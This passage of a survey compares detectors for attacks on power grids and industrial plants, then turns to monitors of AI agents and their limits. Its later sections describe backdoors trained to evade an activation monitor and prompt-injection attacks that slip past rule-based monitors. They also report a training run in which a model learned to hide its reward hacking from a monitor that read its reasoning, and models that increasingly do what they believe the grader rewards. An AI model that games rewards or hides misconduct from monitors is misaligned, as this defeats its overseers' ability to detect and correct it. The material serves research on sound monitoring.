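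In 2024, Lakshminarayana and colleagues wrote that real-world demonstrations of moving-target defence were still lacking, especially for changes in reactance. D-FACTS devices already control power flows in some networks, so the uncertainty is mostly about using them for this defence. Most studies compare the grid's steady state before and after a change, and few examine the brief swings in voltage and frequency during it. It is also unknown how much frequent switching would wear out the devices, or whether grid operators would accept deliberate disturbances to a system they are trying to keep stable.

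## Testing a detector against an opponent that adapts

Falsified readings that fit the measurement model can still look wrong to someone who knows how the grid usually behaves, because they may imply a pattern of loads that never occurs at that hour or a sudden jump from the state five minutes earlier. The residual test does not use this evidence, since it relies only on the current readings and H. Researchers have trained machine-learning detectors that do use it, and these score well on collections of sample attacks. They do much worse when the attacker designs the attack with them in mind, so a good score on sample attacks may say little about how well a detector would protect a real grid.

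### Detectors that learn what is normal

Earlier statistical methods for catching falsified readings that the residual test misses compared new readings with historical ones. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (Sayghe, Hu and colleagues, 2020) reports that these methods often failed when the falsified readings followed the same distribution as the historical ones. An attacker could do this by replaying old readings. Machine learning seemed more accurate and better able to cope with a changing grid.

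A typical learned detector is a neural network that classifies one set of readings as normal or falsified. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, trained one on 5,000 sets of normal readings from a simulated grid and 5,000 sets altered by adding some Hc, which lets them pass the residual test. Because the simulated loads varied only between 80 and 120% of their usual values, the normal readings covered a small part of what the grid could physically produce, and a false state could easily fall outside that part. Four versions of this detector correctly classified between 89 and 99% of normal and falsified readings in networks of 14, 30 and 118 buses.

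Scores like these can be too high because of how researchers divide their data. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, used 300 decision trees to sort half-second windows of network traffic and electrical measurements into normal operation and five kinds of attack. They scored this detector by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. When they shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test data, the score was 0.96. But neighbouring windows are very similar, so the training data contained near-copies of the test data. When they trained the detector on earlier windows and tested it on later ones, the score averaged 0.88, and on the last quarter of the data it was 0.80. Four other types of model lost 0.05 to 0.12 in the same comparison. Even the lower scores may be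 too high, because each kind of attack came from its own recording session and a detector could have learned to recognise the session instead of the attack.

### Attacks aimed at the detector

None of the attacks in these tests was designed to fool the learned detector. An attacker with access to the detector, or to a copy of it, can try different alterations until it classifies one as normal. In image recognition, tiny changes to the pixels are often enough to fool a classifier. On a grid, the altered readings must also pass the residual test. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) finds that this makes methods taken directly from image recognition ineffective, but adds that researchers have since designed attacks that get past both the residual test and the learned detector.

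Hoque and colleagues simulated such an attack on the 14-bus network, using the linear model. A detector trained on falsified readings of the form Hc scored 0.97 on ordinary examples. An automatic search for alterations that the detector would accept lowered its score to 0.33. In a variant where some lines had no meters, the detector caught only 26% of the attacks. The researchers then expanded the training data with alterations that the detector had missed, which raised the detection rate to 53% but lowered the score on ordinary data from 0.89 to 0.84.

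Chen and colleagues' results were even worse for the defender. Each of their four versions of the neural network used a standard method of making it harder to fool, such as training it on attacks aimed at it. Against an attacker who kept probing the current version, all four had a detection rate of zero on all three power networks.

### Four published industrial detectors

An attacker may be able to fool a detector without any search or any knowledge of the physical process. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four detectors for industrial plants from papers at leading security conferences. Their attacker, who does not know the alarm threshold, disturbs the plant while sending the detector false readings prepared in advance. These are recordings of normal operation, a constant value for each sensor, or random numbers with the sensor's usual average and spread.

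The table shows the share of the attack data each detector flags (its detection rate) before the false readings are introduced and with the most successful kind of false reading.

| What the detector checks | Source of the data | Original detection rate | Lowest rate with false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor's pattern over time | Water-treatment testbed | 63% | 6% |
| Learned rules about many sensors | Simulated water network | 47% | 0.05% |
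| One sensor's accumulated prediction errors | Simulated water network | 28% | 0% |
| Three sensors together, now and 100 time steps later | Simulated treatment plant | 100% | 0% |

The second detector had learned rules about what normally accompanies an event, such as a valve opening or a level changing. If every reading stays constant, no event occurs to break a rule. False values for only 4 of the 43 sensors and actuators reduced its detection rate to about 1%.

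The fourth detector did much better overall than in the last column. Constant and random values had no effect on it, and only a replay of all three sensors fooled it completely. When the attacker replayed two of the three, it still flagged 77% of the attack data. Erba and Tippenhauer attributed this to the detector comparing readings both between sensors and over time. When they removed either comparison, simpler false readings could also fool it.

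The researchers had to rebuild the second and third detectors from published descriptions, and they could not reproduce the second one's original results on two other datasets. The first three detectors also missed many attacks before anyone tried to deceive them. But the failures follow from what these detectors check, so more faithful copies would probably have failed too. The researchers note that a human operator would easily spot most of the false signals.

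### Pools of detectors

Chen and colleagues propose replacing the single neural network with a pool of networks. They make ten copies of a base network, slightly change each copy's weights at random, and retrain the copies on different sets of falsified readings. They also train some copies on attacks aimed at a detector. The copies decide by majority vote, and an alteration that fools one may not fool most of the others. The control room replaces the whole pool from time to time.

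In simulations on the 14-bus network, a pool with six specially trained copies caught 94.2% of the attacks. It caught more than 99% when the utility also changed some line reactances and retrained the networks for the altered grid. This combination needed only one specially trained copy and raised generating costs by 0.1%. Reactance changes of the same size without the pool caught only 9% of the attacks.

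The attackers in this test did not adapt to the new defence. They knew the base network and the old reactances perfectly and designed their attacks to fool that network, but they knew nothing about the copies in the pool. The attackers who had reduced the four hardened networks to zero had been able to probe the current version, so the comparison favours the pool. Someone who knew all ten copies could look for an alteration that fools the majority, and the simulations did not measure how hard that would be.

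Chen and colleagues rely on replacing the pool before an attacker can learn it. They cite estimates of how long an attacker needs to learn the grid's parameters, but learning to evade the pool is a different task and could take more or less time.

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested changing pools of detectors against attackers that adapted. One of the pools was Morphence, the design that Chen and colleagues adapted for the grid. The attackers began with little knowledge and learned by submitting programs and seeing whether the defence flagged them. Averaged over all the defences in the study, their most successful method got 72% and 90% of the malware past in two Android collections, and 69% in a Windows collection. In another test, programs that had already fooled Morphence fooled it in all of 100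 attempts. A stricter rule, which flagged a program if any one detector in a group flagged it, was harder to evade but caused many false alarms.

These percentages do not apply to power grids. A grid attacker may never see the detector's outputs, and every failed attempt risks an alarm. Malware detection also has no equivalent of changing the reactances. But the study shows that a pool can change regularly and still fail against an attacker who learns from its outputs.

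### Measuring harm instead of detections

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to evaluate detectors against the best-informed attacker. This attacker controls a sensor or a piece of equipment, knows the detector's model, detection test and threshold, and always stays below the threshold. Because the detection rate is zero by definition, the evaluation measures how much harm the attacker can do.

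Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The curve assumes that the attacks stay the same at every threshold. Suppose instead that the attacker always keeps the deviation just below the threshold. If the control room lowers the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2, the deviation falls by a third, but the detection rate is zero at both thresholds and the ROC curve is a flat line at the bottom of the graph. Urbina and colleagues point out that any other measure based on the detection rate also fails to show this reduction, whatever kind of system the detector monitors.

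Their alternative begins with a quantity that matters for safety, such as the level of water in a tank. They calculate the most an undetected attacker can change it per unit of time, and plot this against the expected time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows less harm.

Dividing the length of an attack-free recording by the number of alarms the detector raises on it gives an estimate of the time between false alarms. To estimate the harm, the test uses an attack that goes as far as it can at each step without triggering the alarm. Such an attack is not always the most harmful over a longer period, so a cleverer attacker might do more damage than estimated.

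### How often false alarms occur

A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector makes a decision. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that checks the readings every five minutes raises about two false alarms a week, while one that checks every second raises about 86 a day. Some stateful tests can also wait for more data before deciding, so the time between their decisions varies. Urbina and colleagues therefore argue that operators learn more from the expected time between false alarms.

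A low false-alarm rate is also misleading when attacks are rare, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. Suppose a plant suffers one attack a year and the detector always raises one alarm for it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a check every five minutes, there are about 105 false alarms a year, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. With a check every second, there are more than 31,000 false alarms a year. Expressing the rate as the time between false alarms shows how much work they will cause. Operators who investigate dozens of them every day may start to ignore the alarm.

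### Adding up small deviations

Urbina and colleagues used their measure to compare stateless tests, which evaluate each moment separately, with stateful tests, which add up small deviations over time. The standard bad-data detector in a power grid is stateless, as were most of the detectors in the earlier research they surveyed.

Their stateful test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. After each reading, the software adds the size of the residual and subtracts a fixed allowance δ for ordinary noise:

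Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

If the result would be negative, the software sets the total to zero. If the total exceeds a threshold τ, the software raises an alarm and starts again from zero. Engineers set δ above the average residual in normal operation so that noise alone does not make the total grow steadily.

Suppose the residual is the difference between a meter's reading and a model's prediction, and ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average size of the residual is then about 0.08. A stateless test with a threshold of 0.3 would give a false alarm about once in 370 readings, and a CUSUM test with δ = 0.12 and τ = 0.4 would give them less often. The table shows what happens if an attacker makes every reading 0.2 higher than predicted.

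| Reading | Residual | Stateless alarm (above 0.3) | Running total | CUSUM alarm (above 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | No | 0.08 | No |
| 2 | 0.2 | No | 0.16 | No |
| 3 | 0.2 | No | 0.24 | No |
| 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.32 | No |
| 5 | 0.2 | No | 0.40 | No |
| 6 | 0.2 | No | 0.48 | Yes |

The stateless test would never raise an alarm, however long this went on. The CUSUM test raises one at the sixth reading, because each residual exceeds the allowance by 0.08 and the excess adds up.

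A fully informed attacker would choose smaller deviations to avoid the CUSUM alarm. Under the stateless test, the attacker can deviate by 0.3 at every reading. Under the CUSUM test, the attacker can deviate by 0.52 once, which uses up the whole threshold, but by only 0.12 at each reading after that. These deviations accumulate if the model predicts each value from the last reported one, as it would for a water level, because each false reading becomes the starting point for the next prediction.

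| Number of readings | Largest undetected error, stateless test | Largest undetected error, CUSUM test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 30 | 12.4 |

The CUSUM test allows a larger error than the stateless test at the first reading but is stricter from the third reading on. In the long run, it slows the drift to 40% of the speed the stateless test allows. It does not stop the drift, because the attacker can always use the allowance for noise.

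### The water-treatment testbed

Urbina and colleagues applied their measure to a room-sized water-treatment plant built for experiments. In one stage, a pump adds acid when the pH sensor reads above 7.05 and stops when it reads below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 would damage filter membranes, pipes and sensors.

They began with a simple linear model of this stage and attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. When they faked a high pH reading to keep the pump running, both the stateless and the CUSUM test raised an alarm. When the pump kept running after commands to stop but reported that it had stopped, only the CUSUM test raised an alarm. The CUSUM test also caught several random attacks, so its detection rate was 100%.

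The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. In a four-minute attack on the pH sensor, the attacker pushed the pH below 5 without triggering an alarm when the CUSUM test used a more detailed linear model. When the test used either of two nonlinear models, which described the plant's behaviour better, the pH stayed above 5 throughout the attack.

They also estimated the speed of the drift from ten attacks. The attacker would need more than five minutes to get below 5 against the most detailed nonlinear model, and less than three minutes against the other two. The figure for the other two is hard to reconcile with the smaller nonlinear model's success in the four-minute run. Given enough time, the attacker could get below 5 whichever model the detector used. A better model delayed the damage by a few minutes, which helps only if somebody notices the problem another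 way in that time. The comparison covered only settings with a false alarm at least every two minutes or so, which no operator would accept.

The results for a water tank were more encouraging. The controller closes the inlet when the sensor reports a level of 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. To cause a spill, the attacker must make the reported level rise more slowly than the real one until the two differ by more than 0.3 metres. The model is simple and accurate here because the change in level equals the water flowing in minus the water flowing out, divided by the tank's area.

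The team ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. With the stateless test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. The CUSUM test prevented a spill at a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. Both tests would have looked useless on an ROC curve because neither detected any of the attacks.

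Urbina and colleagues consider one false alarm every 170 minutes tolerable. That is more than eight a day, or about 3,000 a year, for a single tank, and a large plant might have dozens of such detectors. The rate is also uncertain because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, long enough for only about three such alarms.

### Real data, testbeds and simulations

The researchers repeated the comparison with recorded data from a large water facility in the United States and with a simulation of frequency control in a power grid. They rate how well each setting suits the two halves of their measure:

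| Setting | Time between false alarms | Harm from undetected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Real operating data | Well suited | Least suited |
| Testbed | Partly suited | Partly suited |
| Simulation | Least suited | Well suited |

Real data contain the irregularities that cause false alarms in practice, but nobody can attack a working water supply to test a detector. A simulation allows any attack, but its noise is only as realistic as its designers made it. A testbed falls in between. It is smaller and tidier than a working plant, and some attacks would damage it. For example, the researchers could not switch the pumps on and off rapidly without damaging them. None of the earlier studies in their survey had used all three settings.

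The water facility had more than 100 controllers. The team used its recorded network traffic to calculate how far an undetected attacker could have falsified a signal over ten minutes. The CUSUM test again allowed less falsification than the stateless test when both had the same time between false alarms. Predicting a signal from a closely related signal as well as from its own past reduced the possible falsification further, provided that the attacker controlled only one of the two signals.

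In the power-grid simulation, the attacker took over equipment that helps keep the frequency at 60 hertz. The CUSUM test did better here too, except at settings that gave a false alarm every few seconds. The choice of model mattered even more than the choice of test. A model that used both the commands and the readings allowed about a tenth of the deviation that a model using only the readings did. A controller that responds to the accumulated error eventually brought the frequency back to 60 hertz, although the attacker could still briefly cause a large deviation. The controller did not provide this protection when the attacker falsified the sensor readings.

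The CUSUM test's advantage is well supported, because it appeared in all three settings. Chen and colleagues' results for pools of grid detectors come only from simulations, so by the standard in the table they are better evidence about the tested attacks than about how often a pool would raise false alarms in a working control room.

### When there is nothing to add up

A CUSUM test adds up only deviations from its model's predictions. Adding Hc to a power grid's readings leaves every residual unchanged, so the running total doesn't change either. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in industrial plants, where an attacker who controls all the sensors and equipment can report exactly what the model predicts while driving the plant into an unsafe state.

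The third detector that Erba and Tippenhauer fooled was the simplest form of a CUSUM test from Urbina and colleagues. It predicts a sensor's next value only from that sensor's earlier values. If the sensor keeps reporting its usual average, the predictions soon match the readings and the running total returns to zero, whatever is happening in the plant, so the test puts no limit on the harm. A model that also uses the commands sent to pumps and valves can compare the readings with those commands, which is probably one reason such models did better in the power-grid simulation.

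When an attack leaves the residuals unchanged, a control room can apply CUSUM to the estimated state instead. Hoque and colleagues tried two versions of this with a nonlinear estimator. The first forecasts a voltage angle from its recent trend and adds up the forecast errors. An attacker can evade it by changing the angle slowly, because the forecast gradually adapts to the false trend. The second learns which combinations of voltages and angles are normal and adds up the estimated state's distance from them. This distance depends on the size of the error, not on how quickly it grew.

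In simulations on the 118-bus network, the second test caught every attack that shifted an angle by 0.05 degrees or more per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it caught 48%, compared with 14% for the forecasting test. In trials without an attack, the second test raised an alarm about 1% of the time and the forecasting test about 7%, so the forecasting test was only slightly better than chance at 0.02 degrees per step. Each trial lasted 40 steps, so the slowest attacks caused an error of at most 0.8 degrees.

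The second test also did not include an attacker who had adapted to the detector. An attacker could change several angles together so that the false state resembles a normal one, and Hoque and colleagues cite earlier work in which such attacks got past similar detectors. This attacker has fewer false states to choose from, which may limit the harm, but the detection rates do not measure this effect.

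Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), in *Grounds for Suspicion*, use the limits on an undetected attacker in a different way. In one simulation, an attacker slowly falsified the level reading of a chemical reactor. The reactor overflowed 34 hours later, and a chi-square detector never raised an alarm. Their system continuously calculates whether an attacker who stays below the detector's threshold could push the plant into an unsafe state, and how close the plant might already be to one, rather than trying to recognise the attack. In simulations of a standard chemical process, it gave warnings well before an undetected attack could have caused damage. A warning means only that an attack could now succeed unnoticed, not that one is under way, so operators can collect more evidence or move the plant to a safer state.

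## AI monitors and the effect of training

Researchers have tested most monitors for AI agents on ordinary mistakes or fixed sets of attacks. Three studies from 2026 tested monitors that check an agent's sequence of steps, apply formal rules to that sequence, or read the model's internal activations. Only the study of activations included an adversary that adapted to the monitor, and only for one kind of attack. AI agents also raise a difficulty that power grids do not, because developers train the model they monitor, and that training can change the evidence the monitor receives.

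### Checking the sequence of steps

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read the record of an agent's run and find the step where the agent went wrong. Each step consists of the agent's written thought, its action and the result. At regular intervals, the monitor labels the record so far as normal or anomalous. If it finds an anomaly, it also gives the number of the first bad step, and the system stops the agent, goes back to the state before that step and lets the agent try again.

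Training such a monitor requires examples of failure, but existing collections contained mainly successful runs. The researchers therefore took correct runs of 13 tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming and web navigation, damaged one step in each, and had a language model continue from there. Some of the resulting runs failed. Others succeeded but wasted steps, for example by looping, and others continued after the task was finished or had become impossible. The final collection had 63,484 runs, half of them normal. People who reviewed a sample of 500 agreed with the labelled type of anomaly in 96% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

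The monitor found 82.5% of the anomalies in runs kept out of the training data, and 82.9% of its alarms were correct. The same language model without the special training found 69%. The trained monitor identified and described the right step in only 54% of cases, though none of the untrained models reached 10%. A version trained without tasks set in simulated physical surroundings detected anomalies in those tasks almost as well as the full version, but scored 38% at locating them, compared with 53% for the full version.

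The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but half the test runs were normal, so its figures imply that the monitor wrongly flags roughly 17% of normal runs. The base-rate problem applies here too. If one run in a hundred were anomalous, fewer than one alarm in twenty would be genuine. A live monitor would also check each run several times, and each check could raise a false alarm.

The test had no adaptive adversary. Nobody tried to make a bad run look normal, so the anomalies are more like the errors of a drifting meter than falsified readings. The scores may also be somewhat too high, because the monitor may have learned partly to recognise a difference in writing style. A language model wrote the rest of every damaged run, whereas the normal runs came from an existing collection.

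### Fixed rules about what may follow what

A monitor can also use rules written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. Such a rule might raise an alarm if an agent looks up an account balance and then sends money within its next five tool calls. These rules need very little computing power, and people can read and check them.

In *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, Zhang (2026) derived eight rules from 847 recorded attacks on an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The attacks were prompt injections, mostly in simulated banking tasks. Two rules raised false alarms on more than 5% of harmless tasks, so Zhang switched them off. Each of the other six stayed within that limit, but their combined false-alarm rate could exceed it.

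Zhang then ran the same attacks on agents that used eight different models. The table shows how many attacks the monitor caught, along with Zhang's estimate of the most that any eight rules of this kind could catch.

| Model used by the agent | Attacks caught | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 75% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 93% |
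| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 13% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 27% |

The ceiling follows if attacks have distinct patterns, with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on, and each rule catches only one pattern. In that case, n rules can catch at most a fraction p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ of the attacks. With 100 equally common patterns, eight rules catch at most 8%. The Gemini models tended to make several tool calls at once, in shorter chains, so their attacks followed more varied patterns. Across the eight models, the monitor caught fewer attacks when the patterns were more varied (a correlation of −0.87), but a model's general ability made no significant difference.

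The argument is sound for rules this narrow, but the estimates are less reliable. Zhang describes counting patterns only among the attacks the monitor missed, while the ceiling should apply to all attacks. The paper measures variety by Shannon entropy, which is zero when every attack follows the same pattern. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reports 2.81 bits, but its breakdown of 135 missed attacks, 81 of which resemble no others, gives about 5.9 bits. New rules derived from that model's attacks also caught no more of them than the old rules, although the estimated ceiling of 27% left plenty of room for improvement. A broader rule could cover many patterns, but it would probably raise more false alarms.

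These problems do not affect the detection rates. No attacker in the study had adapted to the monitor, and detection fell from 75% to 6% because different models carried out the attacks in different ways. Zhang notes that someone who knew how the monitor worked could vary the attacks deliberately, but Zhang did not test this.

### Reading the model's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) measure how this list changes from one layer to the next, just before the model writes its first word. They expect smooth changes on ordinary requests and sudden jumps when something diverts the model from its task.

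If hₗ is the list from layer l, the change and its score are

δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ)/σₗ‖

Here μₗ and σₗ are the average and standard deviation of each number in δₗ, calculated from 200 harmless requests. The software puts the scores from all the layers on a common scale, collects them in a list z, and combines them:

D = √((z − z̄)ᵀP(z − z̄))

The list z̄ contains the average scores on harmless requests, and P is the inverse of their estimated covariance matrix. The monitor raises an alarm if D exceeds a threshold, which should happen for about 10% of harmless requests.

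D² is close to the bad-data detector's J, since both add up squared deviations, weighted by how much they normally vary. But Min and colleagues' monitor has no physics to define what is normal, so it relies entirely on the 200 examples, which have to resemble the model's actual work. A general set of instructions did not transfer to email or programming tasks.

The researchers tested the monitor on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The tests covered backdoors (harmful behaviours that are trained into a model and set off by a hidden trigger), jailbreaks (prompts designed to overcome a model's safety training) and prompt injections.

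| Threat | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, average for each model | 91–99% | 12.5–15.7% |
| Jailbreaks, by technique and model | 62–100% | 13–22% |
| Injected text instructions | 100% | 13–19% |
| Injected code in programming tasks | 43–100% | 13–19% |

A false-alarm rate of 15% would be a serious problem for an agent, which may call its model dozens of times in one task. If false alarms were independent, about 4% of tasks with 20 calls would finish without one. The tests used single requests, so they did not measure how the monitor would perform over a long run.

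In two of the 56 backdoored models, the harmful behaviour also appeared on ordinary requests, and the monitor missed about 77% of the triggered requests. Min and colleagues leave these models out of their headline averages because the method assumes that a backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears. But the monitor could also miss any other bad habit that a model acquires in training. If the model already had the habit when developers recorded the harmless examples, the monitor would treat it as normal.

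Min and colleagues also tested an adaptive adversary who knows the whole detector and trains the backdoor to keep D low. The table shows how many triggered requests passed the monitor as the adversary put more weight on avoiding detection, for three published kinds of backdoor in one model.

| Weight on avoiding detection | BadNet | Sleeper | VPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
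| 2 | 15.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 4.0% | 76.5% |

A simpler monitor that read only one layer did much worse, missing between 35% and 98.5% of the triggered requests. Combining the layers helps because the adversary has to suppress the signal in all of them at once. Min and colleagues suggest that further pressure would eventually stop a backdoor from working, which would limit how well an adversary could hide it. This may be true of BadNet and Sleeper, whose rates levelled off, but it is hard to reconcile with the result for VPI, which went from fully detected to mostly undetected in the last step. The researchers did not test adaptive jailbreaks or prompt injections.

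### How rare adaptive tests are

Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on AI agent security, of which 47 were mainly about attacks and 12 about defences. They found that adaptive tests were rare and that runtime monitors were still at an early stage. Most evaluations used a single session, and many detectors for harmful inputs judged only one message, so the results provide little evidence about attacks spread over a long conversation. Only four papers dealt with weaknesses in how agents use tools or run code, where a mistake can do lasting damage.

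The review also questions the common practice of using one language model to check another, because an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the checker too. Few studies have tested for this. TrajAD and Zhang's rule-based monitor are newer than the papers in the review, but they have not been tested against adaptive attackers either.

### Outsiders who control what the agent reads

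An adaptive test has to specify who the attacker is and what they can change. An outsider who plants instructions in a web page or an email can change the agent's inputs but usually not the model or the monitor. To improve an attack, the outsider needs some sign of whether the last attempt worked, and each failed attempt may trigger an alarm. Improving the attack is easier if the outsider can buy the same agent and practise on it privately. An outsider who supplies the model itself, as in the backdoor experiment, has far more control.

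Defenders can also adapt. *HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to redesign a monitoring system automatically, changing when the monitor checks a proposed action, how it assesses the risk and what happens after an alarm. On one benchmark, the monitored agent resisted the attack in 98% of cases with this system, up from 39% without any defence. But the redesign relied on examples of the attacks, and the researchers found that different attacks called for different designs, so an outsider who switched to an unfamiliar kind of attack might regain some of the advantage.

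### How training pressure works

When developers penalise a model for triggering a monitor's alarms, training favours both good conduct and misconduct that the monitor misses. The balance between the two can shift during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the behaviours that score well become more common.

Suppose a model behaves well in 90% of its attempts. In 9% it commits misconduct that the monitor flags, and in 1% it commits misconduct that the monitor misses. Good conduct completes the task 60% of the time, for an average score of 0.6. Misconduct always appears to complete the task and scores 1 if the monitor misses it, but the developers subtract 1 for an alarm, so flagged misconduct scores 0. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies each behaviour's share by e raised to the power of its average score, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

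| Rounds of training | Good conduct | Flagged misconduct | Missed misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 5 | 92% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 62% | 0.02% | 38% |

After five rounds, alarms have fallen by about 95% and total misconduct has fallen slightly. After ten rounds, the monitor raises almost no alarms, but more than a third of attempts involve misconduct. Without the penalty, misconduct would have reached 86% of attempts, but the monitor would have flagged nine-tenths of it, so the developers would have known about it.

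This shift occurs only if undetected misconduct scores better than good conduct. If both scored 1, their relative shares would not change, and only the flagged misconduct would disappear. The calculation also assumes that the behaviours are independent. A real model may generalise, so that penalising one kind of misconduct also makes similar kinds rarer, including some that the monitor misses.

Developers can create a weaker form of this pressure without including alarms in the score. If they train several versions of a model and release the one that triggers the fewest alarms, they may choose the best-behaved version or the one whose misconduct is hardest to detect.

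### Google's training accident

Google found signs of such an effect in one of its training runs. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. The penalty made the model less likely to discuss reward hacking but did not stop the model from doing it.

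Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned about 80 of these, down from about 89, and left about 46 unmentioned, up from about 11. These figures are rough because the 26% refers to signs of hacking, not confirmed cases. But anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have seen an improvement while its behaviour was getting worse.

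Google also examined a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning from the scoring process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. However, the evidence comes from only two runs, and the one with the penalty was small and not part of any production model. The figures also do not show that the model meant to hide anything, because training can remove words that lower the score without giving the model a plan to deceive. A monitor that reads the reasoning loses the same evidence whether or not the model intended to hide it.

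Dragan and Popa cite this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer can still monitor the reasoning during training, as long as the results do not affect the score. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI has since extended coverage to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Wider coverage gives developers more evidence, but its value depends partly on keeping that evidence out of the training signal.

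### Whether training teaches models to please the grader

Besides learning to avoid certain words, a model could learn the more general skill of working out what its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares their aims.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents about what the grader and other authorities prefer. One copy learned, for example, that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, each doing what it believes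 the grader rewards, the model's behaviour depends on that belief. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, because the models might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a programming task.

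| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's tendency to side with the grader also grew on average across 14 programming evaluations, although its strength varied between them. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training, so training seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular. In a separate open model, training on reward hacking increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

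Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because they talked so much about honesty, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than the absolute rates. The experiment is also weak evidence of how o3 would behave after the safety training that developers normally add before release. It concerns what a model does when it believes a grader wants something, which is different from getting past a runtime monitor. But Højmark and colleagues include monitors in their definition of a grader, and a model that behaves well mainly to satisfy a grader has less reason to do so when it believes nobody is checking.

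Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, addresses why such tendencies spread. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Exploiting a fault in one programming exercise helps only in that exercise, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help everywhere. Encouraging the latter would be an unwelcome side effect of more varied training, which is a common remedy for narrow bad habits.

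Some evidence indicates that reinforcement learning matters less than these studies suggest. In an informal research update, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seemed to come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate chosen examples. The team had not expected this result and warned that it might not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The two findings could both be true if most of a model's character comes from these earlier stages and later reinforcement learning makes it more attentive to graders, especially when that training continues for a long time.

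### Models that reason about being watched

Training changes a model gradually over many attempts. A model could also adapt within a single task, without further training, by behaving differently when it infers that it is being monitored.

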